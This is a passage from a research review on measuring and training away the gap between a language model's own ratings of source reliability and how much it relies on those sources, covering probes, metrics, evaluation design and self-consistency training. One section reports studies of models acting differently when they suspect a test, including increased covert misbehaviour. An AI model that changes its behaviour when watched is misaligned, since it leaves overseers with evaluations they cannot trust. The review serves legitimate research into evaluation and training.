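Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, report a larger mismatch in medicine. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 descriptions of patients and messages from patients. Physicians had labelled 144 of these as hazardous, and the model's answers detected 65 of them (45.1 per cent). A probe on the model's activations ranked a random hazardous case above a random harmless one 98.2 per cent of the time (its AUROC).

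The two percentages measure different things, so Basu and colleagues are wrong to subtract one from the other and report a 53-point gap. The cases may also have been too easy for the probe. Of the 144 hazards, 132 came from a physician-written set, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages. A probe that recognised only which set a case came from would score about 83 per cent. The probe evidently detected more than that, but its score may greatly overstate how much it detected about medical danger. The keyword search that classified the model's answers could also have missed warnings phrased in unexpected words.

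Attempts to use the decoded information mostly failed. The researchers pushed the model's activations towards those from cases where it had detected the hazard. The strongest push corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had detected. A weaker push corrected 5, fewer than the 7 corrected by a random push of the same strength.

Studies differ on how much knowledge a model's activations contain beyond what its answers show. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) found that a simple statistical model trained on activations often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's own written answers, even for a reasoning model. But in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to the model's output raised the AUROC for detecting errors by at most 0.06, on a scale of 0 to 1. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in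 Small Language Models* (2026) reports that activations predicted correct answers at most about 3 percentage points better than features of the prompt did. Its explanation is that activations must contain a model's decision to refuse, because they produce it, but need not contain whether an answer is true.

The same reasoning applies to a site's reliability, a fact about the world that a model need not represent to write an answer. The closest evidence on sources, from Pradhan and Goley, does not favour this explanation. They found that information about how rigorous the analyst's method sounded was present in the activations and affected the estimate, while information about whether the numbers were possible seemed to be absent. In neither case did they find information that was present but had no effect.

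### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test all five explanations on the magnesium example, in which the model calls the supplement seller unreliable when asked and then repeats the seller's figure of 31 per cent. For each explanation, the table lists a change to the example and the result that would support it.

| Explanation | What the researcher does | Supporting result |
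|---|---|---|
| Nobody asks for the judgement | Asks the model to rate the seller before it answers or, as a control, to rate an unrelated site | Only rating the seller greatly reduces reliance on it |
| The judgement loses to the page | Has the model rate the seller, then replaces "31 per cent" with "155 of 500 adults" | Reliance falls when the model cannot copy the figure |
| Training rewards following text | Trains one copy of a model on accurate documents only, and another on documents whose accuracy depends on the source | The copy trained on accurate documents relies more on every source, including new ones |
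| The model learned separate lessons | Trains two small models on the same text, with publishers' names attached for only one | Both rate sources equally well, but the one trained with names applies its ratings more |
| Information does not reach the answer | Applies a probe while the model writes the figure, with no question about reliability | The probe distinguishes the seller from a reliable source, but reliance is the same for both |

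The unrelated site in the first row matters because any question about reliability may make a model more cautious in general. When told to check statistics, Sonnet 4.5 became more doubtful of both valid and impossible ones. If rating an unrelated site reduced reliance on the seller as much as rating the seller did, the model would have become more cautious without applying its judgement of the seller. It would probably rely less on the national health survey too, so the user would lose a good figure along with the bad one.

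## How the gap can be measured

A researcher can measure the gap between a model's judgement of a source and its use of that source in three steps. In a fresh conversation, the researcher asks the model how often the source is right about claims of a certain kind. In other conversations, the researcher sets a task with and without a page from the source, and records how much the page raises the log-odds of its claim. The last step is to compare this shift with the one that the model's own rating would justify under Bayes' rule:

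gap = observed shift − log((K − 1)r/(1 − r))

Here r is the share of the source's claims that the model says are true, and K is the number of possible answers. The gap is positive when the model gives the source more weight than its rating justifies, and negative when it gives less.

In the magnesium example, suppose the model assigns equal probability to ten possible figures, so "31 per cent" starts at 0.10. When asked, the model gives the supplement seller's statistics a 25 per cent chance of being right. That rating justifies raising the probability to 0.25, a log-odds shift of log 3, or 1.10. But the page raises it to 0.78, a shift of 3.46. The gap is 2.36, which means the page raised the odds by a factor about ten times larger than the model's own rating justifies.

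The rating question has to name the kind of claim (here, statistics about supplement use) because trust in a source can reasonably vary by subject, as it did in Guan's river experiment.

The rating and the task also have to be in separate conversations, because a rating in the context can change the answer. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked for both in one prompt, which also told the models to change their answers more for more reliable sources. They found a correlation of 0.46 between ratings and answer changes, which therefore measures how well models apply a rating they have just given when told to. The correlation may be much lower when the prompt doesn't mention reliability.

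### Sorting cases by judgement and action

Many tests record whether a model used a source but not how much it relied on that source. *From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) provides a simpler method for such tests by sorting cases according to whether the model judged correctly and whether it acted correctly. Li, Yue and colleagues developed the method to study how models use tools such as search engines and weather services, and did not test how models judge sources.

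Researchers gave 18 models 1,076 tasks. In one prompt, the model saw a task and a list of tools, and marked each tool as necessary or unnecessary without attempting the task. In another, it carried out the task with the tools available, and the researchers recorded which it used. The table shows the results for two versions of Qwen3-235B on the 310 tasks that were impossible without tools.

| Judgement and action | Standard version | Reasoning version |
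|---|---|---|
| Both right | 53.23% | 92.16% |
| Right judgement, wrong action | 43.87% | 4.31% |
| Wrong judgement, right action | 1.29% | 2.35% |
| Both wrong | 1.61% | 1.18% |

Li and colleagues define the directional gap as the share of cases in which the model judges correctly but acts wrongly, minus the share in which it judges wrongly but acts correctly. The gap was 42.6 points in the standard version of the model and 2.0 in the reasoning version. Both versions judged about 97 per cent of the tasks correctly, so nearly all of the improvement was in the model's actions.

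Reasoning does not always have this effect. DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, had a directional gap of 44.5 points on the same tasks. On the 398 tasks that needed no tools, Qwen's reasoning version correctly judged this more often than the standard version, but was much more likely to use a tool anyway. The standard version judged only 32 of these tasks correctly and used a tool in 7 of them, while the reasoning version judged 98 correctly and used a tool in 79.

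Averaging over different kinds of tasks can hide such failures. The standard version's directional gap was +42.6 points on tasks that required tools and −37.2 on tasks that didn't. Its average, with the mixed tasks included, was −3.0, which looks like close agreement between judgement and action.

Another limitation of the directional gap is that it always equals the share of correct judgements minus the share of correct actions, because cases in which both are correct cancel out. A model that judged correctly but acted wrongly in half the cases, and did the reverse in the other half, would have a directional gap of zero even though its judgements and actions never matched. Researchers should therefore publish the share of cases for each of the four combinations of correct or incorrect judgement and action.

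Measuring only whether a model's actions match its judgements is also misleading. Li and colleagues point out that an agent that names the wrong tools and then uses them scores perfectly on agreement. Similarly, a model that calls a tabloid reliable and then repeats its stories is consistent, but its users still get bad information.

### A worked example with 100 unreliable sources

Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 sources that several expert lists rate unreliable. The model rates 90 of them unreliable and 10 reliable. In separate tasks, it either states a source's claim as fact or avoids the source.

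| The model's rating | Uses the source | Avoids it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable (correct) | 54 | 36 | 90 |
| Reliable (wrong) | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

The model's total misuse is 62 per cent. The developer can tell from this figure how often users would receive a claim from an unreliable source as fact, but not why.

The model used 54 (60 per cent) of the 90 sources that it rated correctly. This conditional misuse rate is the most direct measure of the knowledge-behaviour gap in the example, because it leaves out the sources that the model misjudged. With 90 sources, the true rate could plausibly be from about 50 to 70 per cent.

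The directional gap is 54 minus 2, or 52 points. Here it equals the fall in total misuse if the model always followed its own ratings. The model would then use only the 10 sources it wrongly considers reliable, so total misuse would fall from 62 to 10 per cent. If the model instead learned that those 10 sources were unreliable but still used 60 per cent of the sources it rated unreliable, total misuse would fall only to 60 per cent.

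Another model might also have a total misuse of 62 per cent but rate only 20 of the 100 sources correctly, using 6 of those and 56 of the other 80. Its conditional misuse rate is 30 per cent and its directional gap is 6 minus 24, or −18 points. If the developer trained this model to follow its ratings, it would use all 80 sources it considers reliable. Total misuse would rise to 80 per cent, so the model needs better knowledge of sources before it is trained to be more consistent.

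The developer could check whether the first model's ratings affect its behaviour by comparing how often it misuses sources it rates unreliable (60 per cent) with how often it misuses those it rates reliable (80 per cent). The difference suggests some effect, but the 80 per cent figure comes from only 10 sources, so the true rate could be below 50 per cent. Sources the model wrongly rates reliable may also look more convincing in a task, which could explain the difference even if the ratings have no effect.

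The developer should run the same test on reliable sources, because a model that refused to use any source would never misuse an unreliable one.

### What each measure misses

The conditional misuse rate is easy to understand, but it depends on where the researcher draws the line between reliable and unreliable sources. A source that the model rates as right 45 per cent of the time can count the same as one rated as right 5 per cent of the time. The rate also doesn't account for what the model would have answered without the page. If the answer would have been the same, the page may have had no influence.

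A rank correlation between a model's ratings of sources and its reliance on them can be calculated without a dividing line between reliable and unreliable sources, but it doesn't measure the size of the differences. A model that always gave the higher-rated source only slightly more weight would have a perfect correlation while barely discounting the low-rated ones.

Another weakness of correlations across different questions is that some questions allow much larger changes than others. Ashkinaze and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of outlets on the same question, with claims that were wrong by the same factor. They counted how often a model changed its answer more for the outlet that experts rated higher. All 13 models did so 51 or 52 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. But both of their measures use the size of a change and ignore its direction, so a model that moved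 its answer away from a tabloid's number would appear to have trusted the tabloid.

The shift in log-odds measures both size and direction, but it requires many answers. Guo and colleagues sampled each question 200 to 500 times per condition. Because a model may still choose the same option every time, which would make the log-odds infinite, they added half an answer to each side of the count. The log-odds for an option chosen in k of n answers are then log((k + ½)/(n − k + ½)). With 200 answers, the log-odds cannot exceed about 6.0, so a model that already favours an option has little room to show a further shift.

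Researchers can largely avoid this problem by using questions on which the model starts with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. Guo and colleagues found that the average shift in that range hardly depended on the starting probability. The shift did vary greatly from question to question, and the questions on which a friend's suggestion strongly swayed a model were mostly the ones on which a dog's suggestion did too (correlations of 0.78 to 0.89 in three small models). Researchers should therefore test every source on the same questions. Otherwise, a source could seem influential only because it was tested on questions where the model is easily swayed.

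Plotting the observed shifts against the justified ones separates a general tendency to believe sources from a failure to distinguish between them. For a model that weighs sources perfectly, the points lie on a line through the origin with a slope of 1. A line with the same slope but 2 units higher means that the model distinguishes between sources correctly but trusts them all too much. A flat line means that the model ignores their reliability. In Guo and colleagues' test with declared accuracies, the slope between 5 and 95 per cent accuracy was about 0.25 for Qwen 3.5 2B and 0.07 for Gemma 4 E2B.

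The measure depends on how accurately the model can express its opinion of a source as a percentage. If a model rates a source at 25 per cent when its other statements suggest 50, the formula will produce a gap caused by the inaccurate rating. Researchers can ask for each rating in several ways and discard sources whose ratings vary widely.

None of these measures shows how much harm a failure does. Lost expected value does, by assigning a score to each outcome, much as Okcu and colleagues did for moves in a grid. Suppose a correct figure scores 1, a wrong figure stated as fact scores −2, and "I found no reliable figure" scores 0. If the model thinks the seller's figure has a 25 per cent chance of being right, stating it has an expected score of

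0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × (−2) = −1.25

so stating it instead of abstaining loses 1.25. With a figure that the model thinks has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the loss is only 0.2. The misuse rate would count each as one failure.

The same scores can be used to decide when another search is worthwhile. If the model could check the seller's figure before answering, it would state the figure if it was correct and abstain otherwise, for an expected score of 0.25. The check is worth making if the penalty for it is less than 0.25.

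However, the developer chooses the scores, and that choice can change whether an answer counts as a mistake. If a wrong figure loses only 0.2, stating the seller's figure has an expected score of +0.10 and is no longer a mistake. A source's value also depends on what the model already knows. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that no rule for consulting a source can be best if it considers only the source, because a source that helps a model on a question it would usually get wrong can hurt a more knowledgeable model.

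A developer with a limited budget could sort a few hundred sources into the four-way table and measure log-odds shifts on a small sample of them. The table would show how common the failure is, and the shifts would show whether the model slightly underuses its ratings or ignores them.

### Controlling what the model reads

Presenting documents in both orders, as Schuster and colleagues did, prevents a model's tendency to choose the first one from being mistaken for a source preference. But that tendency can still hide a real preference. In their test, models that favored a position more strongly tended to have weaker source preferences (a correlation of −0.4). Answer labels can also interfere. When they added the option to abstain, they numbered the answers so that the model would not confuse them with the letters on the tables, and tried all six orders of tables and answers.

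After swapping the source labels on fixed texts, the researcher can swap the texts under fixed labels to find out whether the model responds to style. Each source should contribute only one document, because an extra copy can influence the model more than the source's reputation does. The researcher should test repetition in a separate condition.

The facts should be unfamiliar to the model, because otherwise an answer that agrees with the page may come from memory. Shah and Ozgur asked GPT-5 each of their questions four times without a search tool and removed any that it answered correctly at least twice. Ashkinaze and colleagues used obscure but real statistics, such as the percentage of Americans who thought of God as a judge in 1973. Ahdritz and Kleiman noticed that models sometimes suspected that invented agencies and crimes were fictional, which is a reason to prefer real statistics.

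The sources in a test should usually be familiar, since a model can have no prior opinion of an invented newspaper. But with familiar sources, reliability can be confused with popularity. Ashkinaze and colleagues therefore chose 132 real outlets, with 22 in each combination of three levels of popularity and two of reliability. The size of the models' changes correlated at 0.07 with popularity and 0.03 with reliability. Both correlations are very small, but if the reliable outlets had also been the popular ones, an effect of popularity could have been mistaken for an effect of reliability.

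The wording of the attribution might also affect the results. "The outlet said the answer is 40" could be a user's mistaken report, which gives the model a reason to doubt the claim regardless of how reliable the outlet is. Ashkinaze and colleagues repeated their test on GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini with the claim presented as a search snippet, or as something the model had confirmed by searching, and got similar results.

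### Scoring the answer

A test should allow the model to abstain and count abstentions separately from wrong answers. In the SMeL Test's first task, "I don't know" was correct, while in the second it was an error. Combining abstentions with wrong answers would mix excessive caution with excessive trust. A condition with only a reliable source shows whether the model abstains because of the source or the question.

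Scoring should also have a separate category for answers that include a warning about a source. The SMeL Test's second task marked an answer wrong if it gave both numbers. An answer such as "the encyclopaedia gives $11 billion, while a fictional story says $9.5 billion" would have failed, although it describes both sources correctly. A better scheme would distinguish between stating a claim as fact, attributing it to a source without further comment, giving a specific reason to doubt it, and not using it.

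This choice can change the result considerably. In the example with 100 sources, if 20 of the 54 answers based on correctly rated sources included a specific warning and the developer counted those answers as acceptable, the conditional misuse rate would fall from 60 to 38 per cent and the directional gap from 52 to 32 points.

Forced choice between fixed options is precise and takes little computation. Researchers can use the probabilities of the answer letters, as Schuster and colleagues did, instead of sampling answers. But a model that can only reply "A" or "B" cannot warn the user about a source. Free text shows what a user would see, although it leads to more scoring errors, even when the scorer only has to extract a number. Ashkinaze and colleagues checked 387 trials by hand and found that their software had misread at least one number in 10.6 per cent of them. Removing likely misreadings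 with a trained classifier hardly changed their results.

Judging whether a warning is adequate is hard, so people should also score a sample of the answers that a model judges. Percentage agreement is a poor check when one outcome is rare. If only one answer in ten contains a warning, a judge that never detects warnings will still match people's scores 90 per cent of the time, but its Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, will be 0. The judge should also be a different model from those under test, as in Shah and Ozgur's study, where Claude Opus 4.1 graded the answers of OpenAI models.

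### Timing and awareness of the test

The rating and the task should be in separate conversations even when the rating comes second, because the model may adjust the rating to fit what it has already written. Both conversations should also use the same instructions about the model's role, since a role such as a political identity can change the rating.

A condition where the model rates the sources first is still a useful comparison, because it shows whether the model can apply its judgement when reminded of it.

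Models may also behave differently if they notice they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that this can bias a result in either direction, because a model may behave well when it thinks someone is checking or badly when it thinks its actions have no consequences. A model that is told to evaluate its sources and shown an encyclopaedia article next to a fan-fiction story could easily guess what the researcher wants to know.

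Evidence is mixed on how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert misbehaviour, while adding reasoning about being tested reduced it. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study of reasoning models in which saying that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found across 37 open models that how well a model detects a test can differ substantially from how much its behaviour changes. A model that recognises a test of source reliability will therefore not necessarily handle the sources more carefully.

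A model may handle sources more carefully if it suspects a test, and a neutral prompt reduces this risk. *CITECHOICE* (2026), a study of how the presentation of documents affects citations, uses a prompt that tells the model it is the answering component of a search product and doesn't mention the comparison between documents. Researchers can also repeat part of an experiment with a sentence announcing a test. If misuse of sources falls sharply, the original result may depend on whether the model suspected it was being tested.

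### Following a search agent step by step

A search agent can apply its judgement of a source at several points, so its final answer alone does not show where a failure occurred. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, found no benchmark that checks every step from a claim to its citation, the cited passage and the reliability of the source.

To measure the gap, a researcher needs a record of every query, search result, opened page and citation. *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026) defines exposure as a document appearing in the results shown to the agent, and inspection as the agent trying to look inside it. An agent's failure to use a good source is evidence of the gap only if the source appeared in those results.

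After the run, the researcher asks the same model, in fresh conversations, to rate every site in the record. Suppose an agent saw 200 results from sites it rates unreliable and 200 from sites it rates reliable, and took no claims from snippets alone.

| Step | Sites it rates unreliable | Sites it rates reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Results shown | 200 | 200 |
| Pages opened | 40 | 80 |
| Opened pages whose claims reach the answer | 30 | 60 |
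| Claims with a specific warning | 3 | 0 |

The agent opened 20 per cent of the results from sites it rates as unreliable and 40 per cent of the others, so its ratings may well have influenced which results it opened. It then used three quarters of the opened pages from each group and rarely added a warning. The developer should therefore concentrate on how the agent uses pages it has already read.

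However, the agent may have opened only the best-looking pages from sites it rates as unreliable, which would justify using many of them. A researcher can test this by replaying the run with one site's name changed, keeping the queries, results and page texts otherwise the same up to the point where the agent writes its answer. If the model rates the new name much lower and the answer stays the same, the model is not applying its rating at that step.

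A replay misses effects that build up over a run. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) notes that the evidence an agent finds early changes its later queries, its choice of documents and when it stops. A report can therefore cite every page accurately and still rest on an unrepresentative set of pages. To measure these effects, the researcher can change the site's name in the first search results and let the agent continue freely. Comparing the queries, the sources returned and the sources cited would show where the runs diverge. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) makes this comparison for different user instructions. Each version needs several runs, because agents behave differently even when given the same input. Shah and Ozgur ran each question ten times per condition.

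Their synthetic web could be adapted to measure the gap. Every site has a hidden credibility score, either between 0.1 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.9, and the number of articles a site publishes is unrelated to its score. A researcher would also need to have the model rate each site after reading a sample of its articles. The researcher could then tell whether GPT-5 accepted the planted false article because it misjudged the site or despite judging it correctly.

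Citations need a separate check. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) treats a citation as faithful only if the cited document influenced the statement. To test this, a researcher can remove the document from the context and have the agent write the answer again. If the claim remains, the agent probably took it from memory or another document, so the citation is weak evidence of which source it relied on.

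Outsiders cannot make these measurements for some commercial products. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) counted how many of its cited pages each system had opened, and found that five systems cited mostly pages they had seen only in search results. Anthropic's search tool returns page content in encrypted form, so the researchers could tell when a Claude model fetched a full page, but not how much of a page it had received from the search. Google's Gemini Deep Research returned only a finished report and its links, with no record of the intermediate steps.

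## Training models to act on their own judgements of sources

A developer who finds that a model relies on sources it rates as unreliable can change the software around the model or train the model itself. Changing the software is easier, because search results pass through it before the model reads them.

### Fixes outside the model

Retrieval software usually ranks documents by how closely their meaning matches the query. A supplement seller's page can therefore rank above a national health survey if its wording is closer to the user's question. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, corrected for this by multiplying the similarity by a reliability weight:

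score = similarity × weight

The weights are set by hand, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers and 0.90 for government pages down to 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text. A blog post with a similarity of 0.9 then scores 0.45 (0.9 × 0.50), below a government page with a similarity of 0.6, which scores 0.54 (0.6 × 0.90).

The researchers ran ten queries on 120 health documents, ten of which made false or misleading medical claims. The share of relevant documents in the top five results rose from 0.48 to 0.72, but a document counted as relevant if it matched the topic, whether or not it was true. The share of misleading documents in the top five fell only from 0.32 to 0.28 (from 16 of 50 places to 14), and it doubled for two queries. A misleading page also escapes the penalty if someone labels it as a government document.

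Even a perfect ranking only changes what the model reads. If every page on a subject is poor, the software still gives the model the best five, and the model can still state their figures as fact.

Developers can also attach a credibility score to each document before the model writes its answer. *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pan and colleagues fine-tuned models in 2024 to take such scores into account. Models probably need that training, since untrusted text kept much of its influence despite a plain warning in Guo and colleagues' tests.

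Jiang and colleagues' own system requires no training. It splits documents into short statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object, and a language model scores each statement's credibility. The system keeps the statements that best combine credibility with relevance, links them into chains of reasoning, and answers from those chains. It outperformed earlier methods on three sets of questions with added misinformation. Because it scores statements individually, it can drop one false sentence and keep the rest of a good page. However, a model given only a statement's subject, relation and object has little basis for giving a low score to a plausible claim such as "31 per cent of adults take magnesium tablets".

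None of these systems makes a model use its own opinion of a source. A developer could come closer by having the model rate each site in a separate prompt and pasting the rating beside the page. This adds a step for every site, and the model may still give the rating too little weight. The goal of training is for the model to use its opinion without this reminder.

### How self-consistency training works

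Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it can reward a model for describing a sensible policy in one conversation and for breaking that policy in another. Self-consistency training compares the two answers and rewards agreement. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) developed a reinforcement learning version and tested it mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024.

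The method uses pairs of prompts. One prompt is a question about how the model handles a certain kind of request, such as requests involving discrimination, and the model replies with a rule of two or three sentences. The other prompt is an actual request of that kind, with no mention of the rule. The model generates eight responses to this request, and a judge scores how well each one follows the rule. Training then makes the responses with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

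The same procedure works in reverse. The researchers can hold one response fixed, have the model write eight rules, and reinforce the rules that best describe the response. They call this explanation training, and they call the version that changes the responses behaviour training. A setting λ between 0 and 1 mixes the two:

loss = λ × behaviour loss + (1 − λ) × explanation loss

Each loss is lower when the consistency scores are higher. When λ is 1, training updates only the responses, and when λ is 0, it updates only the rules.

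One of the paper's examples shows how much this choice matters. A user asks the model to check university applicants' personal statements for "cultural fit", for instance by flagging candidates from minority backgrounds who might struggle. The original model had a rule against promoting discrimination but offered to do the analysis. After behaviour training, it refused. After explanation training, it still offered to help, but its rule now covered only things like suicide instructions, explosives recipes and public figures' home addresses. The judge gave both trained models a perfect consistency score.

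Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) put this method into a general framework in *Position*. A consistency requirement specifies how a model's outputs must be related when its inputs are related in a certain way. For example, two prompts that ask the same question but express different user opinions should get the same answer. The model scores 0 if it meets the requirement and −1 if it does not. When one output describes the model's own behaviour, training can change either the description or the behaviour, which they call self-description and self-alignment respectively. Making a model's answers follow its source ratings would be self-alignment.

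The position paper argues that checking two answers for consistency is often easier than specifying the right answer to each, so developers could train on large amounts of unlabelled data. It also recommends combining consistency with an ordinary training objective, because even a perfectly consistent model can be useless.

### What the coin and refusal experiments found

The coin experiment tested explanation training using a score that can be computed without a judge. Pres, Ruis and colleagues invented 100 coins with different probabilities of landing heads, from 10 to 90 per cent. They fine-tuned the model to write sequences of flips for every coin, but taught it to state the probability for only 50 of them. The model learned to imitate the other 50 coins but could not state their probabilities.

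Consistency training used 40 of those coins. In one prompt the model wrote a sequence of flips, and in another it stated the coin's probability of heads, p. For a sequence with h heads and t tails, the score was

score = [h log p + t log(1 − p)]/(h + t)

Suppose the model writes 70 heads and 30 tails. It scores −0.61 if it states a probability of 0.7, −0.69 if it states 0.5, and −0.76 if it states 0.9. The statement that matches the model's own flips scores best, so training can improve the statement without revealing the true probability.

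On the ten coins left out of consistency training, the R² between the model's stated probabilities and its flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64. An R² of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the stated probabilities are no better than always giving the average. A comparison model that learned the correct probabilities of all 90 other coins reached 0.62. The training therefore seems to have taught the model something general about reporting its own behaviour, although ten coins is a small sample.

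For the refusal experiment, the researchers used 756 requests that test a model's safety rules. There is no formula for checking whether a response follows a written rule, so they had a jury of eight copies of Llama judge the responses, each told to favour or reject a particular ethical theory. The jury should disagree more about a vague rule, such as "be respectful", than about a precise one.

They then had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each rule and write new requests that Llama ought to refuse. The original Llama refused 36 per cent of them, compared with 92 per cent after explanation training and 62 per cent after behaviour training, the version that matters for using sources. Explanation training changed the rules and held Llama's responses close to the original ones. The 92 per cent figure therefore means that Gemini could better predict what Llama would refuse, not that Llama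 had learned to obey its rules.

Behaviour training reduced the share of harmful requests from the HarmBench set that succeeded against Llama from 15.0 to 0.5 per cent. Training on rules and responses together reduced it to 3.5 per cent. General knowledge, measured on 200 MMLU questions, stayed within about two points of the original score.

It is less clear that behaviour training made Llama follow its own stated rules. The researchers also trained a control model by rewarding responses that Llama endorsed, without showing the judge any rule. The control did slightly better than the behaviour-trained model on the requests Gemini wrote. Another test measured how much a rule helped Gemini predict Llama's responses to 400 borderline requests:

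gain = (accuracy with the rule − accuracy without it)/(1 − accuracy without it)

For the behaviour-trained model, reading the rule lowered Gemini's accuracy from 78.5 to about 72 per cent, a gain of −0.29. For the explanation-trained model, the rule raised Gemini's accuracy from 73 to about 95 per cent. The researchers suggest that the original rules were too vague, so training on them moved Llama towards generally safe behaviour rather than any particular rule. A model that starts with a vague rule about preferring good sources might likewise become more cautious without becoming better at telling sources apart.

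### How the method could apply to sources

A source rating can be much more precise than a rule about refusals. In the magnesium example, developers would ask the model in one prompt how often the supplement seller's statistics are correct, and it might answer 25 per cent. In another prompt, they would supply the seller's page and ask how many adults take magnesium tablets, without mentioning reliability. A grader would only have to decide whether the answer states the figure as fact, gives it with a specific warning, or says the model found no reliable figure. A formula could then score that decision against the model's 25 per cent rating.

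As in the previous section, suppose a correct figure stated as fact is worth 1, a wrong one −2 and an abstention 0. Suppose also that a correct figure with a warning is worth 0.5 and a wrong one with a warning −0.1. The consistency score is then the answer's expected value according to the model's own rating. If the model thinks a figure has probability r of being right, stating it as fact scores r − 2(1 − r), and stating it with a warning scores 0.5r − 0.1(1 − r).

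| The model's rating of the source | States the figure as fact | Adds a specific warning | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.70 | −0.04 | 0 |
| 25% | −1.25 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0 |

With these illustrative values, the best response is to abstain at 10 per cent, warn at 25 and state the figure plainly at 90. If the model has other evidence about the figure, r should be the probability given both that evidence and the rating.

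The training data would need to include the same page under the names of both well-rated and badly rated sites. If every page came from a site the model distrusts, the model could score well by attaching a warning to everything. Pres, Ruis and colleagues had a similar problem with another model, Qwen3-8B. It complied with almost every request before training, so the data hardly tested when its rules called for a refusal, and a vague rule could score as well as a specific one.

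The table also shows why training should update only the answers. At a rating of 25 per cent, the highest possible score is 0.05. If training could also change the rating, the model could rate the seller 90 per cent reliable, state the figure without qualification and score 0.70. Training would then reward the model for overrating an unreliable site. In the previous section's example of 100 unreliable sources, a model that raised all its ratings would have no knowledge-behaviour gap left, but would still misuse 62 of them.

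A developer can prevent this by collecting the ratings before training and scoring every answer against that fixed list. The ratings may still drift, because the same weights produce both ratings and answers. When Pres, Ruis and colleagues trained only one kind of output, they added a penalty for shifting the other kind from its original form. The developer should also ask for the ratings again after training.

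The score must depend on the claims in the answer, because a model penalised only for citing poorly rated sites could keep the seller's figure and cite a hospital instead. Running the question again without the seller's page would show whether the figure depended on it. The position paper raises a similar concern, that outwardly consistent behaviour does not guarantee honesty.

Self-CTRL has shown results on coins and refusals, but not on sources. Testing it on sources with a small model would be affordable, since each refusal run took about 24 hours on one H100, a chip common in AI research.

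### Training a model to keep its preferences

Schuster and colleagues did train a model on source preferences, with a narrower aim. They wanted Gemma 3 4B to keep preferring the same source when a less credible one repeated its claim. They froze one copy of the model as a teacher and trained a second copy on pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one table appeared twice. The loss has two parts:

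loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is 0 when they are identical. Suppose the teacher gives a civil registry's date a probability of 70 per cent when each source appears once, but the student gives it only 40 per cent when a social media user's table appears twice. D is then about 0.18, which adds 0.15 to the loss, and training pushes the student's probability back towards 70 per cent. The first part of the loss keeps the student from drifting when nothing repeats.

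The researchers trained on newspapers and private individuals, then tested on government agencies and social media users. The table gives averages over seven training runs, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Effect of repetition, before | After | Preference for government without repetition, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government and an unnamed source | 45.9 | 9.6 | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Government and a social media user | 33.2 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 9.1 |

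Against an unnamed source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2 per cent and the model kept 72.5 per cent of its preference. The improvement extended to types of source not used in training. But the trained model was also prompted to consider credibility, so the figures combine the effects of the prompt and the training.

The training taught Gemma to match the preferences it already showed in its choices, which may differ greatly from what it says about sources. Gemma originally had only a weak preference for a government agency over a social media user, so a student that copied the teacher perfectly would have the same weak preference.

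A developer could fix this by calculating the target from the model's stated ratings. With the accuracies assumed earlier for the registry and the user, the target for the registry's date would be about 83 per cent, compared with about 53 per cent implied by the teacher's preference. Training the model towards 83 per cent, with and without repetition, would address the repetition effect and the gap between the model's ratings and its choices.

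### Moving the answer or the judgement

Research on the generator-validator gap offers direct evidence about which side to train. The generator is the model when it produces an answer, and the validator is the same model when asked whether an answer is correct. The two can disagree, as when Gemma 2 2B gave "fruit" the highest probability as a completion of "Olives are a kind of" but answered no when asked whether olives are fruit.

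In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained models to rank answers in the same order as generator and as validator. Their main method changes the validator to match the generator. It raised the correlation between the two sets of scores by 31.8 points on average, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Applied to sources, this method would teach a model that repeats a tabloid's claims to judge those claims true. The researchers also tried changing the generator to match the validator. The table shows results for both versions on Gemma 2 2B, on tasks about word categories and synonyms.

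| Task | What training moved | Correlation | Validator AUROC | Generator accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | Nothing | 76.4 | 97.0 | 83.7 |
| Categories | Judgements | 94.2 | 93.5 | 83.8 |
| Categories | Answers | 87.1 | 95.6 | 90.2 |
| Synonyms | Nothing | 58.4 | 86.1 | 77.7 |
| Synonyms | Judgements | 76.6 | 87.0 | 51.1 |
| Synonyms | Answers | 47.1 | 72.4 | 79.3 |

Training the model to bring its answers closer to its judgements made the answers more accurate on categories. The same training barely improved the answers on synonyms, made the judgements much worse and left the two further apart. Moving the judgements on synonyms towards the answers raised the correlation between the two but made the answers much less accurate. Training one side can therefore damage the other, so a developer who trains only a model's use of sources cannot assume that its ratings of them will stay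 accurate.

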